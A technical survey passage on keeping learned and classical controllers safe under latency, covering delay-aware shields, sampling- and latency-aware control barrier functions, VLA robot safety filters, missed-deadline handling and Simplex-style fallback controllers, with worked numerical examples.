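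A grid world shows how much the delay reduces performance. A robot collects treasures while a child chases it, and the shield has to prevent them from colliding. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The robot has to stay further from the child's last observed position as the delay grows. Just over half of the loss comes from the first step of delay.

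In these runs, the shield chose the replacement action that kept the robot the most steps from a collision, averaged over the robot's possible states. A second rule, which favoured states in which the robot could tolerate the longest delay, gave nearly the same result at a delay of three steps, with 27.5 treasures and 122.7 interventions.

### Late information and deliberate waiting

In timed games, including those behind the shields of Bloem and colleagues, "delay" means that a player chooses to wait before acting, and both players always have up-to-date information. Chen and colleagues use "delay" to mean the age of the information. In their games, several observations and actions of different ages can be in transit at once. A timed shield can therefore handle clocks precisely and still fail when its observations are late.

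Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches in future work. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) studies timed games in which the controller schedules actions that take effect later, which is equivalent to acting immediately on delayed information.

In their example, a conveyor belt carries a box past four stations. The box spends 8 to 10 s at each, and a piston must push it off at the fourth. The controller can schedule the piston to move either 13 or 22 s later. When the box reaches the second station, it is 16 to 20 s from arriving at the fourth and 24 to 30 s from leaving it. If the controller schedules the piston at that moment with the 22 s delay, the piston always hits the box. If the box can spend as little as 6 s at a station, it may leave the fourth only 18 s after reaching the second, and no strategy is certain to work.

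Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if any number of actions can be pending, because the queue can then act as a computer's unlimited memory. If the number of pending actions is limited, an algorithm can convert the game into an ordinary timed game for UPPAAL to solve, in at most doubly exponential time. A controller with a fixed control period and a maximum latency always has such a limit.

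### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires a known maximum delay. If the shield allows for three steps and an observation arrives after four, the environment has had one more move than the table covers. Measured latencies don't establish such a maximum. In the design of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the policy and the shield receive the same late observations, but a shield with its own radar could use a smaller δ than a policy that waits for a large vision network, if the radar has a proven maximum delay.

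The shields also assume that observations arrive in order. According to Chen and colleagues, observations arriving out of order don't make the problem harder as long as none takes longer than the maximum delay. A program can hold early observations until that delay has passed and then release them to the shield in order, while the policy can still use them immediately.

Chen and colleagues left open how much a controller could gain if delays were random and usually short. In *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) instead keep the delay fixed and let the controller choose actions at random. Such a controller can win with probability 1 some games that no deterministic controller can win under the same delay.

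A shield for random delays would probably have to accept a small risk, and small risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that permits an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within four steps can still be kept to 10%. In their example, one action carries a 10% risk and the other is safe. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the policy could always choose the safe one afterwards. A policy that takes the risky action four times in a row has a 34% chance of reaching an unsafe state.

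Finally, the model has to be correct. In the pedestrian example, it limits a person to 1 m per half-second step. A child running at 4 m/s covers twice that distance, and after three steps could be 3 m closer to the car than the shield allows for. The model also fixes how long each action lasts. In the running example, coasting for 0.1 s is safe at 21 m from the obstacle. If the next command is late and the car coasts for 0.5 s, it is 13.5 m away and can no longer stop in time.

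Newer methods relax the requirement for an exact model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each set of exact transition probabilities with a range estimated from data, and guarantees safety with high confidence for the worst case in that range. Brorholt and colleagues build their game from simulated samples of the machine's motion when exact calculation is too difficult. Their shields are only statistically safe, and their method still assumes the controller acts at fixed intervals.

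## How can a filter that corrects each command allow for delay?

A shield looks up safe actions in a table, which becomes impractically large when the grid has to be fine. A safety filter instead solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the machine in a safe set of states. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it.

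### The smallest safe change

The filter limits how fast h may fall. If the machine is in state x and executes command u, the rate of change of h must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. The filter picks the command u that satisfies the condition and minimises

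‖u − u_policy‖²,

so it passes on the policy's own command whenever that command is safe.

The discrete-time condition compares successive samples:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ) h(xₖ), with λ between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.4, for example, h may lose at most 40% of its value in one step.

A simple example is a cart that is x metres from a wall, where the command u sets the cart's speed towards the wall. With h = x, the continuous condition becomes u ≤ γx. If γ is 1 per second and the policy outputs 3 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 10 m from the wall and cuts it to 2 m/s at 2 m. The cart keeps slowing down and never reaches the wall.

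For the car in the running example, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/12. If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ 6(γh/v − 1).

At 15 m/s and 25 m from the obstacle, h is 6.25 m. With γ = 1 per second, the filter makes the car brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder.

### Why a correct condition can still fail

A digital controller checks the condition at each sample and holds the command until the next. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall, γ is 4 per second and the control period is 0.5 s. The continuous condition permits 4 m/s, and at that speed the cart hits the wall after 0.25 s, before the next check. The discrete condition prevents this crash, but like any check made only at samples, it can miss a violation between them.

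Latency causes a different error, because the filter checks a state that the machine has already left. If a command takes effect 0.2 s after the measurement it is based on, a car moving at 15 m/s is by then 3 m closer to the obstacle. With a measured gap of 25 m, the filter requires 3.5 m/s² of braking, but the true gap is 22 m, for which the condition requires 4.7 m/s².

The error is worse if the obstacle first appears 20 m ahead. The filter calculates that the car can stop with 1.25 m to spare. By the time the brakes act, the gap is 17 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 4.6 m/s even under full braking.

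### A margin for the time between samples

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, tighten the condition so that it covers the whole interval between samples. For a period T and a command that affects ḣ directly, the new condition is

ḣ ≥ −h(1 − e^(−γT))/T + ½MT,

where M is an upper bound on the size of h's second derivative during the interval. The first term ensures that h doesn't end the period lower than the continuous condition would allow. The second covers the error from assuming that h changes at a constant rate. As T approaches zero, the formula turns back into the continuous condition.

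The proof also covers the moments between samples. With the largest permitted second derivative, the lower bound on h is a parabola that opens downwards. It isn't negative at either end of the interval, so it can't be negative anywhere in between.

The cart's speed is constant between samples, so M is zero and the new limit at 1 m from the wall is 1.73 m/s. After half a second, the cart is 0.14 m from the wall. For the car, with a sampling period of 0.1 s and accelerations between −6 and 2 m/s², the required braking rises from 3.5 to 3.7 m/s². Sampling at 10 Hz affects the car much less than 0.2 s of latency does.

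The guarantee requires an exact model, a fixed period and a valid bound M. It also assumes that each command takes effect at the moment of measurement, which means the filter takes no time to compute. In the tests, the program estimated M from five points in each interval.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with a period of 0.1 s. The robot had to drive around a circular obstacle and reach a target zone within 5 s. They wrote the deadline as a second barrier function. Its safe set is a circle around the target that shrinks to the size of the zone by the deadline, so a robot that stays inside the circle arrives on time.

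When the robot initially pointed straight at the obstacle or 15° to one side, the ordinary filter let it cross the obstacle's edge. The sampling-aware version prevented this, but at some point no command satisfied all the conditions. At larger starting angles it failed in the same way, this time because the deadline condition was too strict.

A relaxed version solved the task from every starting angle and also completed a 22 s task with three obstacles and three target zones. When the conditions conflict, it lets h fall faster than the normal limit but not below zero, so the safety guarantee remains. Relaxation can't help when every available command would make h negative.

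### Checking the state in which the command will act

The natural correction for latency is to predict the state in which the command will take effect. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, consider a machine that executes each command τ seconds after the controller issues it. Like a verifier that models delay, the controller stores the commands already on their way. It uses them and a model of the machine to calculate

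x_p(t) = x(t + τ).

The filter then applies the barrier condition to the predicted state x_p instead of the current state. This predicted state responds to new commands without delay, so the usual proof applies.

If the car coasts for 0.2 s, h will be 3.25 m. If earlier commands make it brake at 3 m/s² during that time instead, h will be 4.78 m and the new command can be gentler.

For the obstacle that appears 20 m ahead, prediction gives an h of −1.75 m, which correctly shows that the car can't stop.

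Kiss and colleagues' controller is called integral because it adjusts how fast the command changes, not the command itself. This lets a barrier function depend on the command as well as the state, so it can also enforce a limit on braking or acceleration. Limits on the command can conflict with limits on the state. As a car approaches its braking limit, for example, the distance condition may require harder braking while the brake condition rules it out. The paper gives a test for whether one adjustment can satisfy both.

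The prediction will be wrong if the delay or the model it uses is wrong. To allow for this, the researchers add a margin to the condition. The margin is largest at the edge of the safe set and shrinks exponentially as h grows. If the margin at the edge is at least as large as the effect of the prediction error on the controller, the machine provably stays in the safe set. If the error is larger but bounded, the machine may leave the set by a limited amount. Adding the margin can make two compatible conditions incompatible, so the engineer has to repeat the compatibility test.

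The simulated test uses adaptive cruise control with a delay of 1.2 s. A car starts at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another that travels at a steady 14 m/s. The rear car's policy tries to reach 24 m/s, and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 1.96 m/s².

| Filter | Delay assumed (s) | Following distance | Acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0 | violated | violated |
| Prediction | 1.2 | kept | kept |
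| Prediction | 0.6 | violated | not reported as violated |
| Prediction with margin | 0.6 | kept | kept |

The required following distance includes 1.8 s of travel, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The car in front never changes speed, which makes the test easier. If it began braking at 8 m/s² just after the measurement, then 1.2 s later it would be almost 6 m closer than predicted. The proof assumes that the delay is constant, that prediction errors have a bounded effect, and that the commands already on their way at the start keep the machine safe until the first filtered command takes effect.

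It also treats time as continuous, and the sampling-aware proof assumes no latency, so neither covers a digital controller with latency. An engineer would need both corrections. The following calculation combines them for the car at 15 m/s with the obstacle 25 m ahead, assuming γ = 1 per second and that no braking is already under way.

| Correction | h used by the filter (m) | Least braking required (m/s²) |
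|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| Sampling every 0.1 s | 6.25 | 3.7 |
| Latency of 0.2 s | 3.25 | 4.7 |
| Sampling and latency of 0.2 s | 3.25 | 4.8 |
| Sampling and latency of 0.3 s | 1.75 | 5.4 |

If the latency is usually 0.2 s but may reach 0.3 s, planning for 0.3 s is a simple way to add a margin for the prediction error. The car then brakes harder than it usually needs to.

### When the model leaves out the delay

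Sometimes engineers don't know the delay, or it comes from a part of the machine that their model omits. The ordinary discrete condition then breaks down, because the new command can't affect the next sample. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, keep the delay-free model but look ℓ steps ahead. They assume that the controller holds the new command for all ℓ steps and require

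h(xₖ₊ℓ) ≥ (1 − λ) h(xₖ).

The cart shows why this can help. Suppose it starts at rest 10 m from the wall, the control period is 1 s, λ is 0.4, and each command takes effect one step late. With ℓ = 1, the filter permits a speed of 0.4x, which is 4 m/s at first. Because each reduction arrives a step late, the cart is 0.4 m past the wall after four steps. With ℓ = 3, the filter permits a third of that speed, and the cart never reaches the wall. But if the delay is three steps, the cart hits the wall even with ℓ = 3.

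Paredes Salazar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object that had to move to a target without exceeding a speed limit, with a delay of one step. The filter kept the object within all its limits with ℓ = 3 but not with ℓ = 1. In another simulation, a two-rotor aircraft had to tilt before it could accelerate sideways, and the filter's model left out the tilting. Looking 0.04 s ahead was not enough, but the aircraft stayed within its limits when the filter looked 0.1 s ahead for horizontal motion and 0.4 s ahead for vertical motion.

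No theorem covers the delayed machine itself. The formula assumes that a command stays in force for ℓ steps, but the filter replaces it at every step. The condition also doesn't check the intermediate states, and the calculation requires a linear model. The engineer doesn't need to know the exact delay but still needs an upper bound on it, because ℓ must be longer than the delay.

### The filter's own running time

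A filter that takes a long time to compute adds to the latency it has to allow for. For the cart or the car, the optimisation has a simple formula and takes almost no time. When a robot works from camera images, its filter first has to locate the obstacles, which often takes longer than the optimisation.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that lets the user state the constraint in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter replaces the control barrier function with a learned estimate of how safe the robot can remain after an action. If the policy's action seems unsafe, the filter samples up to 200 alternatives and chooses the safe one closest to the original.

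One step takes about 220 ms on average, but the robot's 20 Hz control frequency allows only 50 ms. Tabbara and colleagues report that the simulator waited for the filter, so the delay didn't affect the results. A real robot would have to pause, hold an old command or execute unchecked actions. Even with the simulator waiting, the filter only reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs in one task and from 84% to 72% in another.

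A faster mode executes the learned safe action without comparing alternatives and takes about 43 ms, nearly all of it spent processing the images and the instruction. Collision rates were similar to the slower mode's, but success at stacking three blocks fell from 52% to 33%. The 43 ms excludes the robot's main policy, which in these tests was a simple script that took under 0.5 ms. Using a VLA model as the main policy would add more time unless it shared the image processing or ran in parallel.

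*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, a filter that uses the VLA model's internal activity to identify the object the robot is about to approach, and treats all other objects as obstacles. The filter takes 49.3 ms per step at 20 Hz, including about 28 ms to find the objects and estimate their positions, 9 ms to identify the target and 11 ms for the optimisation.

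This is an average over 200 steps and is just within the 50 ms budget, so a step that takes 1.5% longer misses the deadline. The VLA model also needs 243 ms to produce a chunk of eight actions, or about 30 ms per action. If the policy and filter ran one after the other, each action would take about 80 ms, so the system could sustain 20 Hz only if the two computations overlapped. The researchers put the policy on a separate GPU, which would allow this.

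Tracking objects is worth the time it takes when obstacles move. Park and colleagues tested obstacles that crossed part of the workspace in 1.5 s. Without a filter, the robot collided in 76% of runs, averaged over four groups of tasks. A filter that located its obstacle only at the start reduced this rate to 71%, while KNOWS reduced it to 27%. KNOWS protects only the robot's hand, and Park and colleagues describe its barrier function as a practical margin, not a proof that the hand can't hit anything.

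### Filtering a chunk or tracking it

The filter also needs to run often enough. For use on a real robot, *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines VLA models with post-processing based on control barrier functions, which corrects each chunk of actions after the policy has produced it. Because the later actions in the chunk are available in advance, a filter could start steering around an obstacle before the robot gets close.

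But a filter that checks each chunk only once can't react to a hazard that appears while the robot is executing that chunk. With eight actions at 20 Hz, the robot may continue for 0.4 s or more before the next check. A filter that checks every action, like KNOWS, can intervene partway through the chunk.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, argue that correcting actions one by one causes a different problem, because the robot can gradually drift from the policy's plan. For example, if each action is a relative movement and the filter shortens one from 2 cm to 1 cm, every later position is 1 cm off. Their filter instead turns the chunk into a continuous path for the hand and tracks it. The filter lets the hand leave the path as far as the barrier conditions require, then brings it back once the way is clear.

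On a real robot arm, the parts of this system run at different frequencies:

| Part | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|
| π₀.₅ produces a chunk of 16 actions | 10 |
| The program updates the barrier function from its map of obstacles | 40 |
| The filter corrects the joint speeds | 150 |

The filter can therefore react to a hazard in the middle of a chunk without waiting for the VLA model, but it still has to wait for its sensors. A lidar, which measures distances with a laser, completes a sweep every 50 ms. If a hazard appears just after a sweep and just misses each later update, the waits add up to about 0.1 s, not counting computing time or delay in the arm. An object moving at 2 m/s covers 20 cm in that time.

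A more detailed map makes the barrier function more precise but slower to compute. On an RTX 4090, a map of the whole workspace took 262 ms per update with 1 cm cells and 6.5 ms with 3 cm cells. Wilkinson and colleagues use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which takes 8.5 ms.

They also tested the filter in simulation with stationary obstacles, running all the controllers at 100 Hz. VLSA, the earlier filter in the comparison, protects only the hand.

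| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. Some of its failures occurred when the arm needed a long detour. The filter kept the arm away from the obstacle, but the VLA model kept planning a path straight through it.

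The real arm completed two pick-and-place tasks in one continuous trial while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee requires the map to cover every obstacle and the arm to follow the commanded speeds accurately. If an obstacle moves fast enough, the map falls too far behind, or the arm would have to exceed its speed limit to avoid it.

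## What should the system do when a deadline is missed?

A safety filter can't correct a command that hasn't arrived, so when a policy's output is late, something else has to determine what the brakes, steering or motors do in the meantime. If the design doesn't specify a response, the system will still have one by default, but it may not be a good one. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) gives the example of a control task that writes its commands to a buffer. If the task is late, the buffer still contains the old command, and the actuator uses it again. The paper recommends preparing for missed deadlines even in systems that have passed a schedulability analysis.

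### No response is safe everywhere

| Response | Can be safe | Can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | A car on a clear, straight road keeps its speed for another 0.1 s | A motor repeats its last torque while holding up a raised arm |
| Command zero | The command sets a robot's speed, so zero stops it | The command sets a joint's torque, so zero drops the arm |
| Track the last plan | The plan covers the rest of a bend | An obstacle has appeared since the policy made the plan |
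| Stop | An arm pauses above a table of stationary objects | A car stops in a motorway lane with traffic behind it |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | At 15 m/s, an emergency brake takes over 25 m from an obstacle | It takes over at 18 m, when the car can no longer stop in time |

Repeating the last torque command after a missed deadline may not hold a robot arm in position. Suppose a 5 kg arm has its centre of mass 0.5 m from the joint, and a motor holds it 60° above the horizontal. Gravity exerts a torque of 5 × 9.81 × 0.5 × cos 60°, or about 12.3 N m, and the motor balances it. If a nudge lowers the arm to 55°, the torque from gravity rises to 14.1 N m. A working controller would increase the motor's torque, but with a held command the motor still supplies 12.3 N m, so the arm falls faster and faster.

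On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes 5 s to stop. A driver behind who brakes just as hard but reacts after 1.5 s needs a gap of 45 m to avoid a collision. Once the car has stopped, it is an obstacle for the traffic behind it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends choosing the fallback based on the machine's physical state. A moving base may brake, a loaded gripper may need to keep a limited grip, and a joint that carries weight may need controlled braking instead of a sudden loss of torque. Holding a load uses energy and heats the motor, so the machine can do it only temporarily and also needs a procedure for putting the load down.

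### Limiting the number of misses

A system may tolerate one late output but be harmed by several in a row. A weakly hard constraint, written (m, K), allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive periods. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) treats a hard deadline as the special case (0, 1). A soft deadline allows any number of misses, so it guarantees nothing. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing weakly hard systems, points out that safety can still be proved under an (m, K) limit.

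An average miss rate can't replace a limit on consecutive misses, because a rate of 1% could mean ten misses in a row every 1,000 periods. At 10 Hz, the car in the running example would then go a second without a new command and travel 15 m.

Suppose this car takes an image every 0.1 s and each output is due 0.1 s later. If an output is late, the computer discards it and starts again with the newest image. If an obstacle appears just after an image is taken, it can take up to 0.1 s for the next image to capture it and another 0.1 s for the output. Each consecutive miss adds 0.1 s. With two misses in a row, the car starts braking after 0.4 s, which meets its braking deadline. With three, it starts after 0.5 s and hits the obstacle. The constraint (2, 3) is strict enough because it rules out three misses in a row.

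For the braking deadline, only the longest run of misses matters. But in steering and balancing, each miss can let an error grow, so frequent single misses may be enough to make the machine unstable.

### From a limit on misses to a stability proof

Suppose an error halves in every period with a new command and grows by half in every period without one. If at most one of any two consecutive periods is a miss, the worst pattern alternates between new commands and misses, and the error is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 every two periods, so it shrinks. If two of any three consecutive periods may be misses, the error can be multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125 every three periods and grow without limit.

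A real machine has several errors at once, such as those in its position and speed, and they affect one another. If the machine and its controller are linear, each period multiplies the list of errors by a matrix, with one matrix for a hit and another for a miss. The order of the matrices matters, so counting the misses is no longer enough. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, therefore calculate bounds on the joint spectral radius,

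ρ = lim max ‖Aₖ ⋯ A₂A₁‖^(1/k) as k → ∞,

where the maximum covers every sequence of k periods that the constraint permits. This is the largest long-run growth factor per period. If it is below 1, every disturbance eventually dies out. A finite automaton that records recent hits and misses excludes the forbidden sequences.

The matrix for a missed deadline depends on what the system does with the late computation. Under the Kill strategy, the computer terminates it. Under Skip-Next, the computer lets it run into the next period and skips the computation that would have started then. In either case, the actuator can hold its last command or switch to zero until a new command arrives.

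Vreman and colleagues analysed a process typical of industrial plants, with a controller that runs every 0.5 s. The table gives their best calculated upper bounds on ρ. A bound below 1 proves stability, but one above 1 is inconclusive.

| Misses allowed | Kill, zero | Kill, hold | Skip-Next, zero | Skip-Next, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in any 2 periods | 1.070 | 1.029 | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| 1 in any 3 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.988 |
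| 2 in any 5 | 1.039 | 1.002 | 0.999 | 1.038 |
| 2 in any 6 | 1.007 | 0.974 | 1.007 | 0.991 |

The system is stable whichever response the engineer chooses if it misses at most one deadline in any three consecutive periods. If it can miss one in any two, the proof succeeds only when the computer finishes the late computation and uses the result. Neither holding the last control input nor setting it to zero is better in every case.

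The bounds are not exact. The direct calculation gave 1.007 for the fourth row, which allows at most two misses in six periods. But any sequence that meets this limit also has at most two misses in five periods, so the 0.999 in the third row proves stability for the fourth row too.

Stability is also a weak requirement. At a growth factor of 0.995, a disturbance takes about 138 periods to halve, which is more than a minute for this process. A car that swerves 2 m out of its lane and then returns is stable but not safe. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) argue that stability can't be the only criterion, and analyse how well a system performs during a burst of misses and while it recovers.

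A safety proof has to show that the machine stays within its limits under every permitted pattern of misses. *SAW* addresses this problem for nonlinear systems, assuming that the computer discards a late result and the actuator holds its last command.

All these proofs assume a limit on misses. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) starts from a limit on consecutive misses and applies its method to an industrial controller that was not designed with misses in mind. For a neural network on a shared GPU, establishing the limit may be harder than the proof, because it requires a bound on the network's running time. The matrix method also requires a linear controller, and neural networks are nonlinear.

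Where a limit on missed deadlines does hold, a system can use the permitted misses deliberately. Banerjee and Hasan describe a scheduler that responds to a suspected attack by clearing a task's memory, restarting the task, or both. It takes only the steps that keep the task within its (m, K) constraint. At 80% processor utilisation, they report an overhead of 0.06%, compared with 29% when no deadline may be missed.

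### A simple controller in reserve

Handing over to a simpler controller is the response with the strongest theory behind it. A prominent design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers have used it in aircraft and robots. This approach is called run-time assurance, and Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, divide it into three parts:

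- an advanced controller, such as a learned policy, which performs well but has no safety proof
- a safe controller, which may be slower or clumsier but provably keeps the machine within a safe set of states
- a decision module, which checks the machine's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge.

The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box. The decision module accounts for everything the machine could do under any command that controller might issue. A late output needs no special rule, because the module already accounts for the command that stays in force until the output arrives.

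### Why the switch must look two periods ahead

Let Δ be the time between consecutive checks by the decision module. The safe controller also runs at least once every Δ. For the car, Δ is 0.1 s, and the safe set contains every state from which full braking would still stop it in time.

Suppose the module checked only one period ahead. At one check, it calculates that the car can't leave the safe set within 0.1 s, so it leaves the policy in control, but the car could leave after 0.11 s. At the next check, the car could leave in 0.01 s, so the module switches to the safe controller. If the safe controller has just run, its first command after the switch comes 0.1 s later, when the car can no longer stop in time.

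The module must therefore switch if any sequence of commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ. If it leaves the policy in charge, the machine cannot exit the safe set until at least Δ after the next check. If the module switches at that check, the safe controller runs at least once within that time and keeps the machine safe from then on.

At a constant 15 m/s, the car travels 3 m in two periods of 0.1 s and then needs 18.75 m to brake, so the module would have to switch with at least 21.75 m left to stop. If the policy can accelerate at 2 m/s² during those 0.2 s, the car covers 3.04 m, reaches 15.4 m/s and then needs 19.76 m to brake, which raises the switching distance to 22.8 m.

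The rule also assumes that the module has the machine's current state. If its measurements are 0.1 s old, the switching distance becomes 24.9 m, just under the 25 m at which the obstacle appears. If they are 0.2 s old, it becomes 27 m, and the fallback can't prevent the collision. A fallback for this car would therefore need faster obstacle detection than a large vision model usually provides.

Desai and colleagues also specify when the advanced controller may take over again. The machine must be in a state from which no command could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ, so that control doesn't immediately switch away from the advanced controller again. They apply the same rule to a drone's battery. The module orders a landing if the drone could use enough charge in the next 2Δ to leave too little for landing from its greatest height. Normal flight resumes only when the charge is above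 85%.

The drone finished a simulated test course in 10 s with the advanced controller alone, 24 s with the safe controller alone, and 14 s with switching. Using the advanced controller alone could cause collisions. In a simulation of 104 hours and about 1,500 km, the advanced controller flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times.

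The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer didn't run it soon enough. The proof assumes that both programs run on schedule, but the software relied on an ordinary operating system's timers. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. Because the safe controller can also miss its deadline, its running time needs a proven bound even if the policy's has none.

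### Commands that expire

For learned policies, *Physical AI* recommends keeping inference out of the control loop. A small local program, the executor, runs at a fixed rate and takes its commands from a buffer. The network runs separately and proposes new action chunks. Only the executor has to meet the control deadline, which requires

C + B + J < D ≤ T,

where C is its longest computing time, B the longest time other programs can block it, J the largest variation in its starting time, D the deadline and T the control period. These must be proven bounds, not the slowest times measured in a test.

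Each command also has an expiry time based on the age of its observation. If the camera took the image at time t, the greatest permitted age is A, and the two computers' clocks may differ by up to ε, the command expires no later than

t + A − ε.

Suppose a robot takes an image at 10.00 s, A is 0.5 s and ε is 5 ms. The resulting actions expire at 10.495 s. If a chunk of 50 ms actions arrives at 10.30 s, the robot has time to execute three of them. If the chunk arrives at 10.50 s, the executor rejects all of it, even if the robot has nothing else to execute. Counting from when the image was taken also includes any time the image spent waiting in a queue.

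A new chunk must also arrive in the right order, respect the robot's limits and join the current motion without a jump. When the last valid command expires, the executor starts the fallback. A late result can't end the fallback. The policy regains control only after the system checks a fresh measurement of the robot's state.

The program that supervises the task needs a time limit too. *Physical AI* gives it a lease, a permission to send commands that expires unless the supervisor renews it. The supervisor may renew the lease only after a full check of the task. A "still running" signal isn't enough, because one part of a program can keep sending it after another part has frozen. To test the lease, the survey suggests freezing the supervisor while its signal continues, as well as shutting it down and cutting the network.

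If the car's commands expire, it can rely on a bound on a timer instead of a bound on the network's running time. Suppose every command expires 0.4 s after its image was taken, and the fallback is full braking. If an obstacle appears just after an image is taken, then 0.4 s later the car is either braking or following a command based on an image taken after the obstacle appeared. This holds however long the network takes, provided the timer allows for clock errors and the time needed to switch to braking. Expiry doesn't help if the network fails to recognise the obstacle in an image.

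Full braking whenever a command expires means that the car sometimes brakes unnecessarily. If the car takes an image every 0.1 s and outputs normally arrive 0.15 s after their images, one missing output does not trigger braking, because the next one arrives before the old command expires. Two missing outputs in a row trigger full braking, even on an empty road. On a motorway this could cause a rear-end collision, so the car would need a gentler fallback there and would have to keep a longer distance from any obstacle.

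### A learned scheduler with a tested fallback

The same pattern can protect the schedule that sets when each network runs. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, a reinforcement-learning policy proposes which job each accelerator runs next. Some jobs have hard deadlines, while others come from users who can tolerate a delay. Every 5 ms, a separate program checks the proposal against a reference schedule that engineers computed in advance and that meets all the hard deadlines.

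The proposal covers a short stretch of time, and it passes the test if the system could safely return to the reference schedule at the end of that stretch. The hard jobs must run in a valid order, and any that finish must finish on time. The proposal must complete all the hard work that the reference schedule would have completed by the end of the stretch. No result may arrive later than the reference schedule needs it for the next step. If the proposal fails, the system follows the reference schedule for that stretch and discards the less urgent work in the proposal.

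In simulations with six accelerators, no job missed a hard deadline. Under heavy load, the learned scheduler also met 81.4% of the soft deadlines, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. The paper describes the scheduler's fallback rate as "very low" and attributes this to training with a large penalty for missing a hard deadline.

Without the test and the fallback, the same scheduler met 99.8% of the hard deadlines. For a task that runs ten times a second, that would mean a miss every 50 s on average. The test removes these misses, and falling back to the reference schedule does little harm because it only delays or cancels less urgent work. When a car falls back to braking, the braking itself can be dangerous.
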